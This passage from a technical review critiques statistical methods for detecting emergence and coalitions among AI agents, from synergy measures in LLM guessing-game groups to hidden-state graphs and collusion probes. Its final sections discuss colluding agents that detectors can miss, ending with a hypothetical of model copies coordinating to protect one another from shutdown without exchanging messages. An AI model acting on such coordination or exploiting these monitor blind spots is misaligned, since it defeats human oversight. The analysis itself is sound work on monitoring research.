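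| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information, $I_3$ | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gain over the best pair, $G_3$ | p = 0.026 | About zero | About zero |

In a separate statistical model that did not use information theory, agents with personas differed from one another more consistently than plain agents did, and agents with the theory-of-mind prompt did so more consistently still. Riedl concludes that groups under all three prompts show emergence, but that only the theory-of-mind prompt makes them stable, goal-directed collectives. Because $G_3$ is about zero under that prompt, he attributes the stability to alignment between pairs of agents rather than to anything that requires three agents at once.

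Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment gives good evidence that prompts change these statistics. The meaning of the statistics is less clear, because the theory-of-mind prompt tells agents to complement one another, and the resulting roles come partly from agents following that instruction.

The practical criterion is also weaker evidence than one would think from its p-values. A test that combined all the groups was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score, which is less than the 5% expected by chance. A positive corrected score doesn't establish that Ψ was positive, because subtracting the shuffled copies' scores raises the result when those scores are negative. With two halves, the error can carry at most 1 bit, so Ψ can never exceed 1, yet some corrected scores were as high as 4.9, which is possible only if the shuffled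 copies scored far below zero.

The shuffling also complicates the triplet result, because it rearranges the game in blocks of two rounds. If a group alternates perfectly between high and low, every block is the same, so rearranging the blocks changes nothing and the corrected $I_3$ is zero even though the group is completely predictable. The near-zero scores of the plain groups, which Riedl interprets as chaos, could partly reflect regular oscillation.

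### Independent agents with memory

Because of the two-bit copy error, memory alone can produce a positive emergence capacity. Suppose two unconnected agents each stay in the same half, high or low, from one round to the next 90% of the time. Each then gives $1-0.469=0.531$ bits about the pair's next state, all of it about its own part, and together they give 1.062. MMI sets the redundancy to 0.531 bits, which leaves

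$$1.062-0.531=0.531\text{ bits}$$

of synergy and no unique information. $I_{\min}$ gives the same result here. BROJA, which avoids the error, gives 0.531 bits of unique information to each agent and no synergy.

Riedl describes MMI as the more conservative choice because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but overestimating redundancy also makes it overestimate synergy. With MMI, 20% of groups had significant synergy, compared with 32% with $I_{\min}$. In their later guidelines, Riedl and Rosas recommend using a second redundancy function from a different family, "able to disagree with the first", and running a check on a simple system for which MMI and BROJA give different results. Neither function used in the experiment would pass that check.

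The practical criterion doesn't use a redundancy function, but independent agents can pass it too. Suppose ten unconnected agents have slowly drifting Gaussian deviations, each with a correlation of 0.8 between successive rounds. Their sum then has the same correlation. After the values are split into a lower and an upper half, the sum gives 0.27 bits about its next value. Each agent gives only 0.019 bits, or 0.19 across all ten, because it makes up a tenth of the sum. Ψ is therefore about $0.27-0.19=0.08$ bits. This is synergy in the formal sense, because the agents' contributions to the sum are more informative when known together, but it comes from adding up the guesses, not from coordination between the agents.

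### What the shuffled controls rule out

A control could still correct the results if it kept each agent's memory and removed only the coordination. The paper's main text describes one of its controls this way. According to the appendix, however, the procedure shuffles the order of the rounds but keeps all the agents' guesses from each round together, so the agents stay aligned with one another. This destroys most of each agent's memory, along with any other patterns over time. In the example of two agents that stay in the same half 90% of the time, the shuffled copies would have about 0.14 bits of synergy in a long game. Subtracting this leaves 0.39 bits, so most of the false synergy remains.

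Shared feedback is a separate problem. All ten agents read the same "too high" and tend to lower their next guess, so they may move together without taking account of one another. Two models that read the same message can look connected for the same reason, because they share a common cause. The table shows what each of Riedl's controls can and cannot exclude.

| Control | What it removes | What could still explain a positive score |
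|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rounds in blocks of two | Most of the order of events | Each agent's memory, shared reactions to feedback |
| Shuffle the guesses among agents within each round | Who made which guess | Stable habits of individual agents |
| Subtract each agent's linear trend | Steady drift | Other kinds of memory, shared reactions to feedback |
| Subtract the behaviour of simulated agents that only follow binary search | Standard reactions to feedback | Habits that differ from binary search |

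Shuffling guesses among agents within each round is the better control for shared feedback. It preserves the group's total and therefore the feedback, so synergy that depends only on this common signal should remain in the shuffled copies. But it also mixes up the agents' individual histories, so an agent with a persistent habit can make the measured synergy higher in the real data than in the shuffled copies without coordinating with anyone.

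The control with simulated agents is the strictest test. When Riedl combined it with three bins instead of two, pairwise synergy was no longer significant for the plain prompt (p = 0.999) or the persona prompt (p = 0.896), but it was for theory of mind (p = 0.025). Riedl takes this as evidence that only theory of mind produces synergy beyond what agents would show without coordinating. However, correcting for testing three prompts would raise the p-value to about 0.075. With three bins and the simpler removal of linear trends, theory of mind is instead the only prompt without significant synergy (p = 0.991), which Riedl attributes to sparse data. The theory-of-mind agents also had the most distinct individual behaviour, which the control with simulated agents does not remove.

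The other models raise a similar doubt. The table lists the results for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts in that order.

| Model | Groups that found the number | p-value for pairwise synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 0.25, 0.02, 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.11, 0.01, 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.006, 0.19, 0.003 |
| Qwen3 | 51%, 71%, 58% | All below 10⁻⁹ |

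No prompt does best across all the models. Qwen3 has by far the strongest evidence of synergy, but its prompt also contained an extra line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. Riedl added the line because the agents had been reasoning in endless loops about how to reconcile binary search with the inconsistent feedback. Repeating a guess is the kind of memory that produces false synergy under both redundancy functions.

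Reshuffling the recorded guesses cannot fully separate the effect of shared feedback from influence between agents, because in this game agents can influence one another only through the feedback. Each guess changes the total, which determines the feedback that every agent reads. Replaying another group's feedback to all ten agents would separate the two effects. The agents would still have their memories and a shared signal, but their guesses would no longer affect what the others saw. This would be a partitioned copy made by intervention, and a real group that scored higher than its replayed copies would show influence between agents. The agents would have little chance of noticing the replay, since they never see the total.

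### Scoring a group that someone has already chosen

Even with better controls, these tests would not search for an agentic subsystem, because the investigator has to specify which series belong to which agent, which agents make up the group, and how many rounds ahead to predict. The practical criterion and the triplet test also need a macro signal. In this experiment it was the group's error, which only someone who knows the hidden target can calculate. Riedl also tried the first principal component of the guesses, which is the weighted combination that varies most. Calculating it does not require knowing the goal, but it may be unrelated to any goal.

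The tests return one score for the whole group. Riedl and Rosas report that the experiment localised synergy to "agent pairs, not triplets", which gives the number of agents involved but not which ones. Taking the median across pairs or triplets would hide a small coalition. If three of the ten agents coordinated closely and the rest did not, those three would form only 3 of the 45 pairs and 1 of the 120 triplets, so the medians would hardly change.

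The pairwise scores could instead serve as link weights in a graph, and an investigator could split the graph at its weakest cut. With MMI or $I_{\min}$, though, the strongest links might simply join the agents with the most persistent habits. The macro signal could also miss a coalition with its own goal. Three agents that secretly tried to keep the total low might do little to make the group's error predictable, so the investigator would need to guess their goal before choosing a signal that could reveal it.

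### Synergy and success

The overall success rates of the GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so Riedl examined whether groups with more synergy did better. Groups that win early leave less data, so he measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and he reweighted the others to compensate. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl estimates that each amplifies the benefit of the other by 27%. He thinks redundancy aligns the agents on a common goal while synergy lets them contribute different things.

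The agents' memory could explain this result more simply. The analysis used MMI, which assigns equal amounts of redundancy and synergy to two independent agents with equally strong memories. A group whose members adjust their guesses steadily would therefore score highly on both, and steady adjustment may well help to end an oscillation. BROJA would count the same memory as unique information, so repeating the regression with it would help to distinguish the two explanations. The estimates are also very noisy, because ten rounds give only nine transitions from which to estimate the probabilities of 16 combinations of a pair's current and next states.

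Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improves performance by increasing synergy. The estimated effect was small and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

None of these results show how the group performs relative to its members, and Riedl says explicitly that the experiment was not meant to show that a team beats a single agent. A team almost certainly does not beat a single agent in this game. Ten guesses from 0 to 50 add up to at most 500, so a single agent guessing the total directly could find it by binary search in at most nine rounds. A group can therefore have plenty of statistical synergy and still do worse than one of its members would alone.

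Testing for a real advantage requires a different comparison. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, ask what else the group's tokens could have bought. If a group uses as many tokens as $n$ agents working separately, they compare it with three alternatives:

- a single agent;
- a majority vote among $n$ independent agents;
- the chance that at least one of the $n$ agents is right, known as pass@n.

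Pass@n is the hardest of the three to beat, because no method of choosing among the independent answers can do better. A group that exceeds it must have produced correct answers through interaction. The table shows results for groups of four agents that all use Qwen3.8-27B.

| Task | How the group works | Group accuracy | Pass@n at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same science question | Two rounds of debate | 90% | 95% |
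| Each agent has some of the facts | Two rounds of debate | 69% | 70% |
| Each agent has some of the facts | Agents choose who reads the messages | 68% | 80% |
| Each agent has some of the facts | Agents forward their own facts | 96% | 65% |

When all agents had the same information, the existing multi-agent methods that He, Cai and colleagues tested did not beat even the majority vote. Interaction helped when it gave agents facts they lacked. The independent agents behind the 65% result each had only some of the facts, so the comparison shows the value of sharing them. A single agent with every fact and the same token budget reached 94%, close to the group's 96%.

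The third row is the most useful for interpreting measures of coordination. Each agent could read one message or give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything and became a hub that nobody had assigned. This organisation raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over groups without transfers. However, the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, with about two-thirds of the tokens going to coordination, and still scored below pass@n. A partition measure might well find strong coupling in such a group, but this would not show that the group was worth the tokens it used.

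He, Cai and colleagues did not calculate synergy, but their successful groups show why it could also be misleading in the other direction. In these tasks, the facts that every agent has point to a wrong answer, and the right one becomes clear only when the agents combine their private facts, so the facts are synergistic. But once the agents have shared those facts, all four can give the same correct answer, which makes their answers redundant. Someone who recorded only the final answers would find redundancy, even though the group had outperformed its individual members.

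## Finding coalitions from the hidden states of AI agents

Agents' hidden states, the activations inside each agent's network, may show more about how the agents worked together than their final answers, which can hide it. Φ-spectral scores a graph of these states, and Berg and colleagues used the graph cut behind the score to look for coalitions. This method still requires someone to specify which activations belong to which agent. A second method, Unsupervised Agent Discovery, clusters variables without those labels.

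### The share of information that crosses the cut

Bailey and Schneider (2026), in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, define Φ-spectral on a graph in which the link between units $i$ and $j$ has their mutual information $M_{ij}$ as its weight. The graph's Fiedler vector splits the units into two sides, $A$ and $B$, and Φ-spectral is the share of all pairwise mutual information that crosses the split:

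$$\Phi_{\text{spectral}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A,\,j\in B}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}}$$

The table applies the formula to six units, starting with the earlier example of two agents with three units each and internal links of weight 4.

| Graph | Φ-spectral |
|---|---|
| No links between the agents | 0 |
| Weak links between the agents | 0.11 |
| Strong links between the agents | 0.53 |
| All 15 links equal, cut into halves | 0.60 |
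| All 15 links equal, one unit cut off | 0.33 |

The last two rows describe the same graph. When all the links are equal, every split has the same normalised cut, so the score depends on which split the calculation happens to return.

Bailey and Schneider found this problem with 50 perfectly synchronised oscillators. All the links were equal, so the score could range from 0.04, if the split isolated one oscillator, to 0.51, if it halved the group. The score rose and fell during the run even though the relations between the oscillators never changed. Bailey and Schneider conclude that the statistic provides little information once every unit carries the same signal.

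Uncoupled oscillators scored around a fluctuating, moderate level rather than zero, partly because each estimate used only ten time steps and three bins. By the bias formula for independent variables, this adds roughly $(3-1)^2/(2\times10)=0.2$ nats to every link. Short stretches of unrelated waves also often line up by accident. Since Φ-spectral is a share, the overall size of the links cancels out, so a graph that contains only estimation error can score as high as a strongly coupled one. The score should therefore be reported with the total mutual information and a comparison with uncoupled data.

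In a third simulation, the oscillators' coupling grew over time, and the score became more volatile instead of rising. The fourth simulation, which gave the clearest result, used a recurrent network whose units inhibit one another according to a fixed graph. The score fell as activity settled on a few units. Each simulation was run once. Bailey and Schneider present them as a proof of concept and say that the score still needs to be compared with exact causal Φ in small systems.

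A search for coalitions mainly uses the split, since it shows which agents are on each side. For this purpose, a low score is more interesting than a high one because it suggests a clear boundary.

### Twelve agents that learn to agree

Berg and colleagues first tried the method on small networks trained by reinforcement learning. Twelve agents formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. In every episode, the members of a group received the same group target as input, and partners also received the same pair target. The agents sent no messages. An agent earned more reward when more of its group chose the most common action, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it matched its partner.

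Berg and colleagues trained the agents for 20,000 episodes, then recorded their hidden states in 150 episodes and estimated the mutual information between neurons sampled from each pair of agents. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

In four of the five runs, the first cut separated one complete group from the other two. In the fifth, it put one agent on the wrong side. The error may come from forcing a two-way cut on three equal groups. The Fiedler vector's values for one group can then be close to zero, so small errors determine their signs. Cutting the pieces again recovered all six pairs in every run.

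In a longer version, two agents from different groups swapped places at episode 10,000. The average reward dipped briefly, then returned to its old level, while each moved agent's mutual information shifted from its old group to its new one. The method found the new groups and pairs in all five runs.

Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden states can reveal a reorganisation that behaviour does not show. The average reward gave no sign of the swap, but a record of which agents act alike probably would have. By episode 5,000 of the original game, all the members of a group chose the same action in over 95% of episodes, so an agent that changes groups starts to match the actions of its new group. The pairs are a better example of what hidden states can add, because when a whole group picks the same action, its actions cannot show which members are partners.

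A separate control tested whether the method just picks out agents that behave alike. Berg and colleagues gave each of three groups a fixed rule for turning inputs into actions and trained every agent on its own to imitate its group's rule. Agents in the same group then agreed 98.4% of the time when they saw the same input. For the measurement of hidden states, however, each agent received its own random input. The results were:

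| Method | Agreement with the three planted groups (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Two ways of clustering the actions | 1.00 |
| Spectral cut of the hidden-state graph | 0.22 |

The average mutual information within the two sides of the spectral cut was 1.01 times the average between them, so the graph's weights were almost uniform. Berg and colleagues conclude that clustering by behaviour finds three coalitions that do not exist, while their method correctly finds none and therefore measures "genuine information-flow coupling".

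### Shared targets can explain the blocks

The control does not support that conclusion, because it changed both the agents and how they received inputs. Networks that exchange no messages and receive independent inputs have independent hidden states, whatever they learned. The same protocol would therefore have given a flat graph for the twelve agents of the main experiment, which also exchanged no messages. When Berg and colleagues instead gave all the control agents the same inputs, the three groups reappeared in the hidden-state graph. They call these groups spurious, but in the main experiment the members of a group shared a target by design.

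A model without learning reproduces the whole hierarchy. In this model, each group target and each pair target is a fair coin toss, and each agent's hidden state just stores the two tosses it receives.

| Two agents | Tosses in common | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Group's and pair's | 2 bits |
| Same group, different pairs | Group's | 1 bit |
| Different groups | None | 0 bits |

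Separating one group from the rest cuts 0 bits. Inside a group, separating the two pairs cuts 4 bits (four links of 1 bit each), while any other even split cuts 6 bits. Recursive splitting would therefore find the three groups and then the six pairs. It would also reflect the swap from the next episode, when a moved agent starts receiving its new group's toss.

The trained networks are more complicated, but the same limit applies. With their weights fixed, and with no common input except the targets, their hidden states are independent of one another once the targets are known:

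$$I(H_i;H_j\mid \text{targets})=0$$

All the mutual information between two agents in this experiment would then come from shared input. Training can still change how strong this information appears, because a network that has learned to use the target may represent it more clearly in single neurons. Measuring the graph before training would separate the effect of shared input from that of training, but Berg and colleagues report no results for untrained networks. The speed of the shift after the swap could also help, since a shift in the first episodes would suggest that the inputs caused it, while a slower shift would suggest learning.

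Work on comparing neural networks gives reason to expect structure before training. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that two random networks with completely different functions can look alike because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in the early layers, and it proposes a correction for input similarity. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained vision networks shown the same images share dimensions far above chance, although these differ strongly from the dimensions that trained networks share. Both papers measure similarity rather than mutual information, but the inputs are the common cause in either case.

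Berg and colleagues list shared input among the method's limits and say that other settings will need comparable controls. This caveat is hard to reconcile with their stronger claim about information flow. The experiment does show that the method can recover which agents receive common information, including when that information is organized hierarchically. That could be useful to someone who does not know how a system distributes its inputs.

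A test of coupling would need agents that influence one another. For example, one could let some pairs exchange messages while every agent works on an independent task, then replace each incoming message with one from another run. Any links that disappeared would have depended on the messages.

### Four names in a prompt

The second half of the study used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. Each prompt described four characters, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. Berg and colleagues used the activations at the four names, halfway through the network, in place of the hidden states of four separate agents. Each condition had 200 differently worded prompts, and they repeated each condition with five sets of prompts. They shuffled which name filled which role and which team came first in the text.

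| What the prompts described | Split found | Sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | The teams | 5 of 5 |
| One team of four | No consistent split | 1 of 5 matched the comparison teams |
| Two groups that interact, with no team names | The groups | 5 of 5 |
| New teams after a reassignment | The new teams | 5 of 5 |
| Team names that conflict with who works together | The named teams | 5 of 5 |
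| The same interactions without team names | The interactions | 5 of 5 |

The most interesting result comes from prompts in which team labels conflicted with interactions. The prompts assigned Alice and Bob to one team and Carol and Dave to another, but said that Alice worked closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone. The split always followed the team names, but it grouped Alice with Carol when the names were removed.

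If acting agents behaved the same way, this would complicate monitoring. A company's system prompts might name its agents' official teams, and those names could mask a coalition that crosses team lines. Berg and colleagues recommend removing or controlling for such labels.

The last row of the table also groups Bob and Dave into a false coalition, even though the prompts described both as working alone. A two-way split has to put each agent on one side or the other, but the prompts also gave Bob and Dave the same role, which could by itself make their activations similar. The average that supports this split includes the link between them.

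Text position could also explain some of these results. In the example prompts, the members of one team appear side by side in one sentence and the other team appears in the next. Shuffling the names and the order of the teams does not change this arrangement. In the prompts with one team of four, neighbouring names did not form consistent groups, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Placing team-mates in different sentences would be a stronger test.

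Even without these problems, the experiment would show how a model represents a described group rather than identify a group that acts. Alice and Bob have no goals of their own, make no decisions and exist only as words in one forward pass. A model reading a novelist's notes about two rival gangs would presumably show the same kind of split. Berg and colleagues also say that the result does not prove that a single language model contains coalitions of interacting agents.

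### Ratios close to one

The split into two named teams was perfectly consistent, but mutual information within the teams was on average only 1.086 times that between them, compared with 1.004 for the single team.

The expected estimation bias is larger than the difference between links within a team and links between teams. With 8 bins and 200 prompts, two independent neurons would appear to share about $49/400\approx0.12$ nats. The six links between the four names added up to 2.58 in the team condition. If that figure is in nats, a ratio of 1.086 implies about 0.45 for a link within a team and 0.42 for a link between teams. The difference is less than 0.04, under a third of the expected bias. A later passage of the paper gives the ratio as 1.16, which would raise the difference to about 0.065. For the single team, the six links added up to 1.13, or 0.19 each, so bias could account for roughly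 two-thirds of the measured dependence.

This does not mean that bias created the teams, because the bias raises all six links by about the same amount, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Subtracting 0.12 nats from each link would increase the ratio from 1.086 to about 1.12. Chance errors differ between sets of prompts, and four items have seven possible two-way splits, so errors alone would be very unlikely to give the correct split all five times. The ratio is therefore evidence of a real but small difference.

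The shuffling of names adds to every link as well. Each prompt uses all four names once, so knowing that one role went to Alice rules her out for the others. Any two roles therefore share

$$\log_2 4-\log_2 3\approx0.415\text{ bits}$$

about the names before the model has processed anything. The wording of the prompt is a further common cause, because it affects the activations at all four names. Like the bias, both effects could make the links strong without favouring either team.

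Berg and colleagues also report the average distance between the two teams along the Fiedler vector, which was 0.94 for the two named teams and 0.30 for the single team. The maximum distance is 1, and a graph reaches it whenever the links within teams all equal one value and the links between teams all equal a slightly lower one, even if the ratio of the two values is only 1.001. The distance therefore measures how cleanly the teams separate, not how strongly. This is also why some of the statistical tests gave extremely small p-values, down to about $10^{-8}$, for differences of this size. Berg and colleagues attribute the strong statistics to low variation between sets of prompts.

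They compare their method with a scalar measure, the sum of all the links. In the three conditions that tested labels against interactions, the sum hardly changed (3.59, 3.49 and 3.81), while the split changed from following the named teams to following the interactions. The sum is a weak baseline because a single total, like the total correlation of the four coin notes, can't show which agents belong together. Other ways of clustering the same graph, or a graph based on the plain similarity of activations, would have been stronger baselines.

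Berg and colleagues list other serious limits. The graph covers only pairs of agents, and the language-model results come from one small model, one layer, four names and a few families of templates. Berg and colleagues propose the method as a first screen to flag possible coalitions for closer inspection, not as a detector of collusion or intent.

### Clustering variables without labels

In all these experiments someone had already decided which activations belonged to Alice or to agent 7. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tries to do without this step. The data come from a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment, recorded as a list of unlabelled variables. The program works as follows:

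1. Keep the variables that change often enough.
2. Link them by mutual information and group them into $N$ clusters.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak.
4. If the test fails, choose a smaller $N$ and cluster again.
5. Sort the variables of each cluster into sensors $S$, actuators $A$ and internal variables $I$. Everything else is external, $E$.

The blanket test asks whether the next internal state and the next external state are independent once the cluster's present state is known:

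$$I(I_{t+1};E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)\le\varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to be above zero because every real boundary leaks.

Sorting a cluster's variables into sensors and actuators has an advantage over a plain cut because it supplies the observations and decisions that any later test for a goal would need. Zarncke proposes such a test, which would infer a reward function from what each cluster senses and does, but the program does not include it yet.

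When agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly joined them into one. The fourth step makes this likely because it responds to a leaky boundary only by using fewer, larger clusters. If no other grouping passes, the program ends with a single cluster that contains everything, which passes automatically because nothing is left outside. A larger $\varepsilon$ would keep more interacting agents apart, but the program could then also accept a boundary that runs through the middle of one agent.

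The second failure occurs when separate agents behave identically. Zarncke's example is solar panels in different places that all respond to sunlight in the same way. Their variables rise and fall together, so the program puts them in one cluster, which then passes the blanket test as one agent. The test cannot correct the mistake because separate agents also have a joint blanket, as in the earlier example of two robots.

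Zarncke found this result counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. In the recorded variables, a hundred identical panels look the same as one panel recorded a hundred times, unless a cloud covers only some of the panels. The number of agents the program finds therefore depends on what happened during the recording.

The program also tends to misclassify variables that rarely change. It needs many samples, and the agents must not change much while they are collected. An unrecorded common cause can shift a boundary or hide an agent. Zarncke is particularly concerned about language models that run across several computers and depend on human operators. The method does not yet find agents in real-world data, but work on it continues. The Foresight Institute's profile page *Gunnar Zarncke* lists it as a 2026 project that aims to give regulators a way to detect agents without relying on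 their designers' descriptions.

### Groups made of copies of one model

In many groups of AI agents, every member runs on the same weights. Copies that read the same system prompt or the same news will have related hidden states even if they never communicate, which can make a coalition appear where there is none or hide a real one.

Suppose every two of ten copies share 1 bit because of common input, and each pair among three of them shares an extra 0.2 bits because the three are secretly working together. The normalised cut around the three is 1.08, only slightly lower than the 1.09 for a cut that wrongly adds a fourth copy, so small errors in the estimates could easily reverse the order. If one could subtract the common bit from every link, only the links among the three would remain.

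Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, use a related correction for agents that are copies of one language model. They score each pair of agents by how much more their internal representations have in common with each other than with those of the remaining agents. When all the agents had the same role, the score usually distinguished runs with a colluding pair from honest runs, without labelled examples. It did no better than chance when the agents had different roles and each was observed only once. They explain that honest agents with related roles also have things in common that the other agents do not share.

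Mistaking agents with the same role for a coalition is likely to be a common problem. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a study of four agents that pass hidden states directly to one another, reports that both an agent's role and the task can be read from those states almost perfectly. A graph of hidden states could therefore put all the reviewers in one group and all the programmers in another, even if the real coalition is one reviewer and one programmer.

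A private instruction is also a common input. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested detectors that scan each agent's activations for signs of collusion. Some of the agents had been instructed to collude but refused. The detectors mostly recognised which agents had received the instruction, although some information about the agents' own decisions remained. Similarly, a search based on mutual information may group agents that share a secret but don't act on it.

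Rerunning the group can remove common input that engineers know about. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so engineers can keep every prompt and document fixed, run the group many times with separate random choices for each agent, and measure mutual information across the runs. The table shows how this would affect two copies that each choose between two options. In the first column, the prompt favours each option in half of the runs.

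| Copies | Prompt varies between runs | Prompt stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected, and both always pick the favoured option | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The first picks at random, and the second reads its choice and follows it 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

When the prompt varies, the unconnected copies look more strongly coupled than the pair in which one agent follows the other. Keeping the prompt fixed reverses this, because one agent's random choices can affect another only through something that passes between them, such as a message or a change to a shared file.

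But copies can act together without passing information to each other. If a hundred copies with the same weights and prompt each decided to protect one another from being switched off, they would share 0 bits under this protocol, even though one goal would predict what they all do. Whether they count as one agent or a hundred depends on the definition of an agent, and a monitor that looked only for information passing between them would miss the plan.
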